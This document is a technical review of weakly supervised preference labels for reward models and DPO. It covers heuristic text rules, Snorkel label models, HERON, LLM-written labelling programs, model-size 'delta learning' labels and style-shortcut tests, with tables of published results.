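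For features without a natural scale, the researchers used lists. They asked GPT-4 for text patterns that might mark good or bad responses, such as expressions of uncertainty, and kept those that appeared at least 10% more often in either chosen or rejected responses than in the other group. They also collected lists of offensive, harmful and obscene words. In HH-RLHF, rejected responses contained more of these words than chosen responses did, with 221 offensive words against 139. In the datasets that GPT-4 had labelled, chosen responses contained more harmful and obscene words. A rule favouring responses with such words would have matched those labels slightly better than chance, but the researchers left it out because they didn't expect the pattern to hold on new data.

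Each rule also needs a cut-off that makes it abstain where the feature is uninformative, for instance when two responses differ by only a few words. A stricter cut-off usually raises accuracy and lowers coverage. To compare rules on both at once, one can ask how accurate the labels would be if a coin toss settled every pair on which the rule abstains. With coverage $c$ and accuracy $q$ on the labelled pairs, the answer is

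$$0.5 + c\,(q - 0.5)$$

On HH-RLHF, the rule against offensive words had the highest accuracy of any rule, 60%, but it labelled only 1.3% of the pairs. If the remaining pairs are labelled at random, its expected accuracy over all pairs is 50.1%. The length rule was 52.4% accurate on the 89% of pairs it labelled, which gives 52.1% by the same calculation.

### Combining the votes

Several rules can label the same pair and disagree. Let $\lambda_i$ be +1 if rule $i$ picks the first response, −1 if it picks the second and 0 if it abstains. If the rules make their errors independently, the probability that the first response is better is

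$$P = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i \lambda_i\Big), \qquad w_i = \log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The weight $w_i$ is the log-odds that rule $i$ is right. A rule that does no better than chance gets a weight of zero, and a rule that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which reverses its vote. The accuracies $q_i$ can come from a labelled sample or, as in Snorkel, from how often the rules agree with each other.

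Suppose three rules label every pair with accuracies of 70%, 60% and 60%. Their weights are 0.85, 0.41 and 0.41. The vote can then go three ways:

| How the rules vote | Share of pairs | Probability that the 70% rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 30% | 84% |
| One of the 60% rules disagrees | 48% | 70% |
| Both 60% rules disagree | 22% | 51% |

The combined label always matches the 70% rule, though only by a narrow margin when both other rules disagree with it, so the combined labels are still right on 70% of pairs. A simple majority vote would be slightly less accurate, at 69.6%. The weaker rules are useful for identifying which labels to trust. Keeping only labels with a probability above 80% leaves 30% of the pairs, and 84% of those labels are correct.

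This fails when rules share their errors. A longer response has more room for numbers, so a rule that counts numbers partly measures length. A rule that favours low lexical diversity also partly measures length, because common words repeat as a text grows. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of French users' votes between pairs of AI responses, similarly found that longer answers tended to contain more lists and bold text, and that many of the associations between style and votes overlapped.

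In the extreme case, the two 60% rules always vote alike, so the formula counts what is really one rule twice. When all three rules agree, the formula still gives 84%, while the true figure is 78%. When the pair opposes the 70% rule, the formula gives that rule a 51% chance of being right, while the true figure is 61%. If a third copy of the 60% rule is added and the copies oppose the 70% rule, the formula lowers that chance to 41%. The true figure is still 61%, so the label, which now follows the copies, is wrong more often than right in these cases.

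Counting per 100 words instead of per response removes much of a rule's overlap with response length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) counts numbers and capitalised words this way. Someone with enough labelled pairs can also fit all the rules' weights in one regression, which gives a redundant rule little weight.

### Ranking signals instead of weighting them

An earlier method avoids double counting by using only one signal to label each pair. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, HERON, which needs only a ranking of the signals by importance. HERON compares two responses on the most important signal and labels the pair if they differ by more than a margin, by default one standard deviation of that signal. Otherwise it moves on to the next signal, and it discards the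 pair if no signal separates the responses. The drawback is that a response that leads by just over the margin on the top signal wins even if every other signal favors the other response.

For code, the researchers gave top priority to the share of tests a program passes, followed by the type of error and then similarity to an expert's solution. On the 5,000 test problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, a model trained this way solved 10.2% within 50 attempts, compared with 9.8% for CodeRL, which used a hand-designed reward. Both solved 1.7% with a single attempt.

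They also applied HERON to HelpSteer, whose responses come with ratings for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and ranked the ratings in that order. The resulting model beat its starting point in 65% of comparisons, while the better of two models trained on weighted sums of the ratings did so in 57%. The ranking may not account for the whole difference, because the HERON model was trained with DPO and the other two with a different algorithm. Three reward models and Claude 3 Sonnet, rather than people, judged the comparisons.

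### How accurate the rules were on four datasets

Hauptvogel and colleagues used four datasets. People labelled HH-RLHF, which has about 169,000 pairs, and the much smaller MT-Bench. The other two are versions of UltraFeedback, for which GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts. The original version picks the better response by GPT-4's overall score. Argilla, a data-labelling company, found inconsistencies in those scores and rebuilt the labels from the average of GPT-4's ratings on separate qualities, such as truthfulness.

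The table gives each rule's accuracy in per cent, with its coverage in brackets.

| Rule favours | HH-RLHF (people) | MT-Bench (people) | UltraFeedback, original (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback, Argilla (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 52 (89) | 70 (95) | 57 (94) | 67 (95) |
| Harder to read | 53 (75) | 60 (69) | 55 (68) | 58 (69) |
| Lower lexical diversity | 54 (51) | 62 (62) | 54 (52) | 64 (53) |
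| More positive sentiment | 52 (84) | 59 (70) | 55 (65) | 56 (65) |
| More numbers | 53 (7) | 64 (63) | 61 (63) | 72 (51) |
| Better text patterns | 54 (28) | 59 (31) | 57 (32) | 61 (29) |
| Fewer offensive words | 60 (1) | – | – | – |
| Fewer harmful words | 58 (4) | – | – | – |
| Fewer obscene words | 57 (2) | – | – | – |
| **Label model, sample used to fit it** | 53 | 68 | 57 | 66 |
| **Label model, remaining pairs** | 53 | – | 57 | 64 |

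The label model, which Hauptvogel and colleagues built with Snorkel, hardly improved on the length rule. If the pairs it skips were labeled at random, the length rule alone would score about 52% on HH-RLHF, 69% on MT-Bench, 57% on the original UltraFeedback and 67% on Argilla's version. The label model was about one percentage point better on the HH-RLHF and original UltraFeedback samples and about one point worse on the other two. The other rules may have added so little because they overlap with length.

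Unreliable human labels explain only a small part of the label model's low score on HH-RLHF (53%). Two people agree on about 63% of these pairs, and correcting for that noise with the conversion formula raises the model's estimated accuracy only to 56%. Some errors arise because no rule checks facts. When a user asked what year Nebraska joined the union, the label model preferred the response "What year?", which is longer, to the correct answer, "1867". The rule that counts numbers should favour "1867", but either it abstained, as it did on 93% of pairs, or the other rules outvoted it.

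Features that predict choices on HH-RLHF better than simple text rules may require reading the response for meaning. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) searched for features automatically and fitted a linear model to them. The features with the largest weights were "includes educational content", "implies a misunderstanding" (which counted against a response) and "is structured with clear, distinct sections". A program can check for sections, but it can't detect a misunderstanding by counting words.

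### Confidence thresholds

The label model gives a probability for each label, so a developer can drop the least certain labels. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (2025) notes that this produces good training data only if the probabilities are reliable, and proposes a confidence interval for each one.

The HH-RLHF probabilities were very unreliable. In one run, 67,176 of 137,484 labels had a confidence of 90% or more. If those confidences were accurate, at least 69% of all the labels would have been correct, even if the rest were right only half the time, but the actual accuracy was about 53%. The log-odds formula wouldn't have produced such high confidence. Even if all six rules that don't use word lists agreed, their measured accuracies would justify a probability of only 68%, and less if their errors overlap.

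A threshold can still be useful if high-confidence labels are more accurate than low-confidence ones. Hauptvogel and colleagues don't report accuracy by confidence level, so their experiment doesn't show whether this is true. An auditor can check by sampling high-confidence and low-confidence labels separately and comparing each sample with human votes.

### Reward models trained on the labels

Hauptvogel and colleagues then trained reward models on a small set of original labels plus varying numbers of weak labels, usually those with the highest confidence. They tested each model on held-out pairs with original labels. The scores below are F1, which is close to accuracy when the two responses in a pair are equally likely to be the better one.

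| Dataset | Original labels | Score without weak labels | Best score with weak labels (number added) | Score stays below the starting point from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 14,472 | 59.5 | 57.7 (956) | 956, the fewest tried |
| HH-RLHF | 7,236 | 56.1 | 56.0 (988) | 988, the fewest tried |
| HH-RLHF | 2,895 | 53.8 | 54.7 (2,432) | 9,839 |
| HH-RLHF | 1,448 | 53.1 | 54.1 (1,051) | 15,315 |
| UltraFeedback, original | 4,838 | 64.3 | 64.7 (476) | 1,802 |
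| UltraFeedback, original | 2,419 | 61.4 | 63.4 (1,890) | 21,242 |
| UltraFeedback, original | 968 | 58.1 | 60.8 (2,106) | never |
| UltraFeedback, Argilla | 5,726 | 71.6 | 73.5 (692) | 2,670 |
| UltraFeedback, Argilla | 2,863 | 69.0 | 71.0 (323) | 3,769 |
| UltraFeedback, Argilla | 1,146 | 65.1 | 68.3 (453) | 5,129 |

Weak labels helped most where original labels were scarce, but by at most about three points. These gains are probably overestimates, because the researchers reported the best of several runs for each and chose it using the test pairs. The HH-RLHF test set has about 16,000 pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of about 0.8 points, so gains of 0.9 points there could be due to chance.

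With too many weak labels, the reward model's performance moves closer to the accuracy of the rules, as one would expect from systematic label noise. With the largest sets of original labels and all the remaining pairs weakly labelled, the reward models scored 52.1 on HH-RLHF, 58.3 on the original UltraFeedback and 65.6 on Argilla's version. The label model's accuracies on the weakly labelled pairs were 53.0%, 56.6% and 64.5%, respectively.

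MT-Bench is the exception. Because the dataset is small, the researchers generated about 24,000 new pairs with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and labelled them with the rules fitted on MT-Bench. A reward model trained on 898 human labels scored 71.2. Adding more than 16,000 weak labels raised the score to 78.2, and adding all of them raised it to 76.0. All 13 runs with weak labels scored higher than the run without them.

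These results are uncertain because the evaluation set has only 386 pairs, which gives each score a margin of error of more than four points. Runs with 1,382, 1,902 and 2,416 weak labels scored 74.1, 77.3 and 72.0, although their training sets were similar. The average over all 13 runs was 74.3, a gain of about three points. The 13 wins aren't independent evidence, because all 13 runs were compared with the same single run, which may have scored low by chance. Nobody labelled the new pairs by hand, so the accuracy of the weak labels on them is unknown.

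A reward model trained on several thousand original labels can label the remaining pairs more accurately than simple text rules can. On HH-RLHF, a reward model trained on 14,472 human labels reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 53% for the rules. The reward models were also about seven or eight points ahead on the two UltraFeedback versions. With only 1,000 to 1,500 original labels, the lead shrank to between zero and two points. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) takes a similar approach, training a weak language model on, for example, 34,000 human labels from HH-RLHF and using its predictions as labels for the rest.

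### Rules that a language model writes

Writing good rules by hand takes time, so several projects have used language models to write them. *ScriptoriumWS* (2025) prompted Codex, an early code model from OpenAI, to write labelling functions. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) shows a model some labelled sentences, asks for rules with at most ten keywords or text patterns each, and tells it to avoid overly specific ones. Both projects label single texts rather than preference pairs.

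*Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) applied the idea to preferences with a system called PAJAMA. GPT-4o wrote 52 short programs that score a response on criteria such as structure, relevance and readability. Each program votes for the response with the higher score, and Snorkel combines the votes. On Prometheus, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, accuracy rose from about 59% with three programs to 82% with all 52, about five points more than a simple majority vote. Writing the programs cost about five cents, while labelling the dataset's 60,000 pairs with GPT-4o would have cost an estimated $184.

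A newer version appears in *Codifying the Judge* by Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs under ten headings, such as completeness and density of evidence. The researchers used up to 500 labelled pairs per dataset to set a margin within which each program abstains, discard programs with less than 50% accuracy, and keep the best of the rest. Between 8 and 21 programs remained for each dataset, and they averaged 78% accuracy over five datasets. Without selection, random sets of programs levelled off at about 71%, and going from 20 programs to 50 added almost nothing.

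Without the headings, the programs repeated each other's logic, and accuracy on one dataset, JudgeLM, fell from 81% to 67%. In another test, 5% of the labelled pairs were enough to fit the combined vote. That test kept the set of programs fixed, so it doesn't show that a few dozen labels are enough for the whole method.

The two versions gave different results for reward models. In the 2025 version, reward models trained on the programs' labels did worse on most tests than those trained on labels from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, by about 10 points on held-out pairs from JudgeLM. In the 2026 version, they still did worse on held-out pairs but did better on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better response, scoring 56% against 52% when trained on Prometheus and 62% against 58% when trained on JudgeLM. Random guessing would score 50%, so neither kind of label produced a good reward model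 there.

People can at least repair a program once they find a bias in it. The researchers had a coding agent edit eight programs to remove rewards for superficial features. In pairs of equal quality, padding one response with filler made it win 17% of the time before the edits and 10% after. Formatting was harder to fix. The edits reduced how often decorative formatting changed the verdict, from 23% of pairs to 14%, but the formatted response won slightly more often, 53% of the time instead of 49%.

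### Better rules or more rule-like labels

Hauptvogel and colleagues conclude that weak supervision works better on AI-labelled data than on the human-labelled HH-RLHF, probably because simple rules can't easily capture human choices. Their table doesn't fully support this, because the label model's highest accuracy on a fitting sample, 68%, was on MT-Bench, which people also labelled.

The 2026 version of PAJAMA has a wider comparison that includes GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge on the same pairs. The researchers had removed ties and pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed.

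| Dataset | Who labelled the test pairs | PAJAMA programs | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 89% | 98% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81% | 97% |
| MultiPref | People (majority of four) | 72% | 76% |
| PandaLM | People | 70% | 80% |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 68% | 74% |

The programs did about 15 points worse on the three datasets with human labels than on the two that GPT-4 labelled. GPT-4.1 did about 21 points worse, perhaps partly because it resembles GPT-4. The human labels were therefore harder to predict in general, not just for the programs.

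How well text features predict human preferences also depends heavily on which responses are compared. Chen and colleagues compared 12 text features with 29,347 ratings that people gave to responses from 21 language models. Length had the strongest association with the ratings. But when both responses came from the same model, the features predicted the preferred one in only 54.8% of 17,908 pairs, close to the 53% on HH-RLHF, whose responses came from a small family of related Anthropic models. MT-Bench compares six different models, including GPT-4, so length there may partly indicate which model wrote a response.

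Labels can also come to match a simple rule more closely even when the labeller stays the same. Both versions of UltraFeedback use GPT-4's ratings of the same responses. Switching to the averaged ratings raised the length rule's accuracy from 57% to 67%, even though the rule was no better at recognising quality.

LLM judges rely on some of the features that rules count. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four LLM judges chose the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that LLM judges' preference for length and vagueness differed substantially from people's. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), Gemma and Qwen strongly preferred longer responses, but Skywork, a trained reward model, showed little preference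 for them.

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs at different intended levels of quality. The longer output was the one intended to be better in 99.3% of comparisons, while people chose the intended output in only 66.9%. A length rule would therefore look almost perfect on these labels, and far better than a person, even though it measures only length.

High accuracy on AI-labelled data is therefore weak evidence that a set of rules captures what people want. An auditor can test this directly by collecting human votes on a few hundred of the AI-labelled pairs and scoring the rules against both sets of labels. Because the responses are the same, any difference in accuracy comes from the labels.

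## Labels from which model wrote the answer

The model-size rule always labels the response from the larger of two models in the same family as preferred. It requires nothing beyond generating the responses, but it can't label existing pairs if the models that wrote them are unknown. In some experiments, models trained on these labels performed about as well as models trained on a GPT-4o judge's labels, but in others they performed much worse than models trained on judge-ranked data.

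### Origin of the rule

Kim and colleagues based the rule on earlier evidence that people tend to prefer responses from larger models and from models with longer prompts. The raw labels were too noisy for stable training, so they added two filters. The first removed responses with phrases such as "I don't know", and pairs whose chosen response was both shorter than the rejected one and short for that prompt. The second kept a pair only if a reward model trained on StackExchange answers agreed with the label.

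They then tested reward models on human-labelled pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF:

| Training data | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Size and prompt labels, both filters | 13,687 | 65.2% |
| The same without the StackExchange filter | – | 63.3% |
| The same without the text filter | – | 55.5% |
| Human labels, single-turn conversations only | 11,738 | 65.2% |
| Human labels, all | 43,835 | 71.8% |
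| None (always pick the longer response) | – | 59.4% |

The filtered labels were as useful as a similar number of human labels. But without the text filter, the reward model did worse than the length rule, so the result depends heavily on the filter as well as on model size.

Prompts also mattered more than size. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 make 160 comparisons between each set-up and Alpaca-7B. A 30-billion-parameter model with five ordinary examples in its prompt won 39 comparisons, while a 7-billion-parameter model with three carefully written examples won 52. With the same careful examples, the larger model won 77. The size rule is therefore safest when both models get the same prompt.

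### The delta learning hypothesis

Geng and colleagues' delta learning hypothesis is that a model can learn from two weak responses even when imitating the better one would make the model worse.

They illustrated this with a model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold sections per response. Training it to imitate responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer responses with three sections over those with two raised the average to 81, and in one example almost every word became a heading. DPO extended the difference between the responses far beyond anything in the data.

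Their main experiment started from Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for training language models. Tülu 3's preference data uses responses from many strong models and GPT-4o scores that cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had been trained on example responses but not yet on preferences. They replaced the responses with new ones from Qwen 2.5 3B (chosen) and Qwen 2.5 1.5B (rejected), producing 264,806 pairs. When GPT-4o relabelled these pairs, its labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of them.

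| Preference data | Average over 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 |
| Qwen responses, size labels | 63.4 |
| Qwen responses, GPT-4o labels | 62.9 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 |

The three kinds of data performed about equally well. The gaps of 0.4 and 0.5 points are too small to rank them, partly because the researchers tried five random seeds for their best set-up and reported the best run. The comparison with GPT-4o labels is the best controlled because only the labels differ. But they differ on just a fifth of the pairs, so similar scores are little evidence of which labeller was right there.

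To check that the direction of the labels mattered, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Training it to prefer its own responses over those of a 3-billion-parameter model raised the average to 64.3, and training it on the reversed labels lowered the average to 63.2. Both changes support the hypothesis, but each is under one point.

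The researchers tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on pairs that preferred the 72-billion-parameter model's response over the 32- or 14-billion one's left Tülu worse than before. During training, Tülu became less likely to write either response, which the researchers suspect is especially harmful when both are much better than Tülu's own.

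The rule can also fail on one type of prompt while working on average. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training) than the 1.5B model, with an average jailbreak resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Training on their pairs lowered Tülu's score from 90.1 to 74.7, while training on the original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1. On jailbreak prompts, the size labels probably favour the worse response, which is a form of systematic label noise.

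### What 80.5% agreement with GPT-4o says about people

Geng and colleagues compared the size labels with GPT-4o, not with people. For context, they quote an earlier estimate that GPT-4 matches human annotators about 65% of the time. If that figure also holds for GPT-4o on these pairs, one can estimate how often the size labels match people. With two possible labels, a size label matches a person's choice when both agree with GPT-4o or both disagree with it. If the two kinds of disagreement are independent, this happens on

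$$0.805 \times 0.65 + 0.195 \times 0.35 \approx 59\%$$

of pairs, slightly less often than two people usually match each other.

Without the independence assumption, the size labels could match people on anywhere from 45.5% to 84.5% of pairs. GPT-4o disagrees with the size labels on 19.5% of pairs and with people on 35%. If these two sets of pairs don't overlap, the size labels and people disagree on 54.5% of pairs and match on 45.5%. If the 19.5% all fall within the 35%, they disagree on 15.5% and match on 84.5%.

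The figure could be wrong in either direction. Close pairs raise it, because GPT-4o is more likely to disagree with both the size labels and people on them. Suppose that on the closest 40% of pairs GPT-4o disagrees with the size label 40% of the time and with people 50% of the time. If the disagreements are independent within the close pairs and within the rest, size labels match people on 63% of all pairs. Shared style preferences lower the figure. If GPT-4o and the larger model both favour a style that people don't care for, the size label will tend to match GPT-4o's choice where people disagree with it. Human votes on 500 of the pairs would replace this 39-point range with a margin of error of about four points.

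### Labels checked against known answers

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked size labels on questions with known answers. It used seven pairs of models, three for maths problems and four for "agentic" search, in which a model looks up information in several steps before answering. Known answers can test the label only when exactly one of the two responses is correct, which was true of 17.6% to 23.6% of response pairs. On these, the size label was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time for search, but only 66.3% to 66.8% for maths.

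Both ranges may be inaccurate. For search, the researchers removed badly formatted responses by the larger model but kept those by the smaller one, which may have made the labels look more accurate. For maths, they report that both answers were wrong on most of the remaining pairs, which is surprising because the larger models solve 74% to 84% of similar problems in the same benchmark, GSM8K. If the checker rejected correct answers because of their format, the 66% figure is unreliable too.

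All seven pairs improved Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than any of the generators, but label accuracy didn't predict the size of the gain. The maths pair with the least accurate labels (66.3%) produced the largest gain, from 72.5 to 77.2 on average, while the search pair with the most accurate labels (89.1%) produced the smallest, from 50.7 to 50.9. An eighth pair, from the ZeroSearch search models, lowered the score on one search benchmark by 1.3 points.

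*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared labels based on model size with labels based on verified correctness, using two datasets of maths problems to train Nemotron-8B with DPO. In one dataset, the preferred responses came from the 7-billion-parameter model s1-7B and the rejected ones from s1-3B, and no answers were checked. In the other, DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, wrote all the responses, and correct ones were preferred over incorrect ones. The two datasets improved Nemotron's maths scores by similar amounts.

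In another experiment, they trained Nemotron on pairs of responses from a single model, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Its maths score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in all four cases, even when the label favoured an incorrect answer over a correct one. Favouring correct answers over incorrect ones worked best, but beat the worst combination by only 1.1 points. If labels that contradict the answer key also help, then similar gains from size labels and verified labels don't show that the two are similarly accurate.

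When Lee and colleagues widened the gap between the models by using stronger ones for the chosen responses and keeping s1-3B for the rejected ones, scores improved on science and programming but barely changed on maths.

### Use in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes using the rule on 200,000 prompts. The developers labeled responses by Qwen3 32B as preferred over those by Qwen3 0.6B, with both models reasoning at length before answering. They didn't use the LLM-judge method from their earlier models because it needs responses from many different models, and few models with openly visible reasoning were available.

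Training Olmo 3 to imitate more Qwen3 32B responses made it worse, but training it to prefer them over the small model's responses improved its scores on many benchmarks. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on the AIME 2025 maths competition from 57.6 to 62.7 and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench from 67.8 to 75.1. Scores fell by two points on both MATH and IFEval, a test of following instructions. These figures measure the whole DPO stage, so they don't show how size labels compare with other labels. For the Instruct version of Olmo 3, which answers without long reasoning, the developers combined size-labelled pairs with judge-labelled ones and report that the two kinds complemented each other.

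### When style predicts the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, identify a problem that more accurate labels wouldn't solve. Even if the larger model always wrote the better response, its style would also differ consistently from the smaller model's. The model in training can then fit the labels by learning that style instead of what makes the responses better.

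They prove how well a single style feature predicts the label. Let $p_c$ be the share of chosen responses with the feature, such as bold text, and $p_r$ the share of rejected responses with it. Someone who can see only this feature guesses that the response with it is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have it. If the feature is more common in rejected responses, they guess the opposite. Their accuracy is

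$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If the two are independent, only the chosen response has bold text in 56% of pairs, only the rejected one does in 6%, and the other 38% are ties. The guesser is right on the 56% plus half of the 38%, or 75% of pairs. Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the formula holds without it, since $p_c - p_r$ always equals the share of pairs where only the chosen response has the feature minus the share where only the rejected one does.

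Generating more pairs with the same two models doesn't shrink the gap, and a dataset-wide average can hide it. Suppose the larger model uses bold text 50 percentage points more often on maths prompts and 50 points less often on an equal number of chat prompts. Bold text then doesn't predict the label overall, but it still predicts 75% of the labels within each prompt type, and a model trained on these labels can easily tell maths from chat.

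The formula applies to correctness too. In Sun and colleagues' most helpful maths pair, the larger model answered correctly 7.7 percentage points more often than the smaller one. Correctness therefore predicts only about 54% of the labels, and any style feature with a gap of more than eight points predicts them better.

To test the effect on training, Curci and colleagues took the prompts from an existing dataset, in which an LLM judge had ranked responses from many models, and generated new responses with fixed pairs of models. When Qwen3-4B's responses were labelled as preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, three of the six trained models scored lower after training than before, while the judge-ranked data improved all six. The researchers then tried four more pairs on four of the models. They also tried larger pools of generators without a judge. The table gives the average change in benchmark scores,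 in points.

| Trained model | Judge-ranked data | Single pairs (average of five) | Seven generators, each always chosen or always rejected | Nine generators, three of them on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

Using more generators improved three of the four models, but the results didn't match those from judge-ranked data. Much of the gain came from IFEval, where the three models improved by 6 to 9 points. For the nine-generator pool, the researchers sorted the generators into three tiers by benchmark scores, since size is a poor guide to quality across model families. Generators in the middle tier wrote the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, so their style was a less reliable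 clue to the label.

This may be why mixing fixed pairs helps less. In the seven-generator pool, each model's answers were either always preferred or always rejected, and the gains were mostly smaller. Sun and colleagues saw something similar when they trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of their three maths pairs. The model scored 74.9, compared with an average of 75.1 when trained on each pair separately. Training a separate set of added weights on each pair and then merging them gave a higher score of 79.3.

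The evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect. During training, models learned to tell chosen from rejected responses about 27% more accurately on single-pair data, but their benchmark results didn't improve to match. Style could explain this, but a very small model's responses may also be easy to recognise as worse. The judge-ranked data also contains different responses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Length alone can't explain the poor results, because pairs from OLMo2 models also gave worse results than the judge-ranked data, and the larger model's response was longer in only 44% to 48% of them. For the Qwen3 and Gemma models, it was longer in 81% to 87% of pairs.

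### Why the two studies disagree

The experiments of Geng and colleagues and of Curci and colleagues differ in almost every detail:

| | Geng and colleagues | Curci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Tülu-3-8B-SFT, OLMo-2-7B-SFT | Six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, plus OLMo2-1B-SFT |
| Main pair | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | Qwen3 4B over 0.6B |
| Length in the main pair | Chosen shorter on average (709 against 776 tokens) | Chosen longer in 82% of pairs |
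| Overlong responses | Some rejected responses repeat text up to the length limit | Removed |
| Learning rates tried | $5\times10^{-8}$ to $5\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ at first, later down to $10^{-8}$ |
| Choice of the final run | Best run, with five seeds for the best set-up | Best settings on separate benchmark data |

Tuning probably explains part of the gap. Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ often did serious damage, and that the best single-pair results frequently came from $10^{-7}$, the lowest rate in their first search. Their first results therefore probably understate what single pairs can do, but later runs with lower rates still produced only small gains.

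The trained models also differ. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had not yet been trained on preference data, so it may have had more to gain than a finished chat model. But OLMo2-1B-SFT was at the same stage and lost 0.1 points on average with single pairs, while gaining 4.8 from the judge-ranked data. Qwen3-8B, a finished model, improved with single pairs in the experiments of Sun and colleagues.

The size gap between the generators probably doesn't explain the poor results on its own. *Olmo 3* reports gains from labels that prefer Qwen3 32B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's, and this pair was one of those that did poorly for Curci and colleagues. However, both generators reasoned at length in *Olmo 3*, while Curci and colleagues turned reasoning off.

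Style may well matter more. Geng and colleagues' main pair at least doesn't reward length, and its rejected responses sometimes repeat endlessly, an obvious fault that a model should learn to avoid. A direct test would be to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT on Curci and colleagues' pairs, using Geng and colleagues' settings. Until someone does this, a developer can't assume that the 63.4 result will carry over to a different model or pair.

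### Testing a dataset for style shortcuts

A developer can check for the problem before training by testing how well style alone predicts the labels. Curci and colleagues did this for responses to GSM8K problems. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to tell chosen responses from rejected ones using 11 features. These included bold text, bullet points, numbered lists, boxed answers and the number of LaTeX symbols, but not length. For a pair of OLMo2 models whose responses differed little in length, the classifier had an AUROC of 83%, which is the probability that it scores a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one. For another pair, picked as an extreme case, the AUROC was 100%.

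For preference pairs, the test can work as follows:

1. Sample a few thousand pairs and separate them by type of prompt, since opposite style differences can cancel out.
2. Compute $p_c$ and $p_r$ for each feature within each type. A large gap is a warning even without a classifier.
3. Shuffle the order of the responses and train a classifier on the difference in each feature between them. Run it with and without length.
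4. Test it on prompts that it didn't see in training, and run the same test on human-labelled or judge-labelled pairs for comparison.

The comparison is necessary because some style features correlate with quality, so a score above 50% is normal even for human labels. A score of 90% on size-labelled pairs would be much harder to explain by quality. That score still wouldn't prove that training will fail, so a short training run on the developer's own model is worth adding.

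If one feature stands out, the developer can drop pairs until it is equally common in chosen and rejected responses. In the example with bold text in 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses, this means dropping 50 of every 100 pairs, all with bold text only in the chosen response. If many features stand out, it is probably cheaper to generate new responses with more models and use some of those models for both chosen and rejected responses.

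## Labels from written rules applied by a language model

Text rules and size labels can't capture whether a response gives dangerous instructions, lectures the user or misses the question. A written policy can cover all of these problems, and a language model can apply it by answering either many narrow questions about each response or one broad question about which response is better. Narrow questions produced better training data in several comparisons, but few of those studies checked the preference labels themselves against people's choices.

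### From a policy to a label

The policy is first split into yes-or-no statements, called propositions. A language model, called the grader, judges each proposition separately for every response. A formula or a set of if-then rules turns the answers into a score or verdict for each response, and the response in the pair with the better result is labeled as chosen. If the results are equal, the pair gets no label.

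Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use a weighted average:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if response $y$ to prompt $x$ meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Suppose the criteria for a question about chest pain are that the response tells the user to call an ambulance (essential), lists other warning signs (important) and avoids jargon (optional). A response that meets only the first and third criteria gets 1.3/2 = 0.65. One that meets only the second and third gets 1.0/2 = 0.5 and loses the comparison, although it also meets two criteria.

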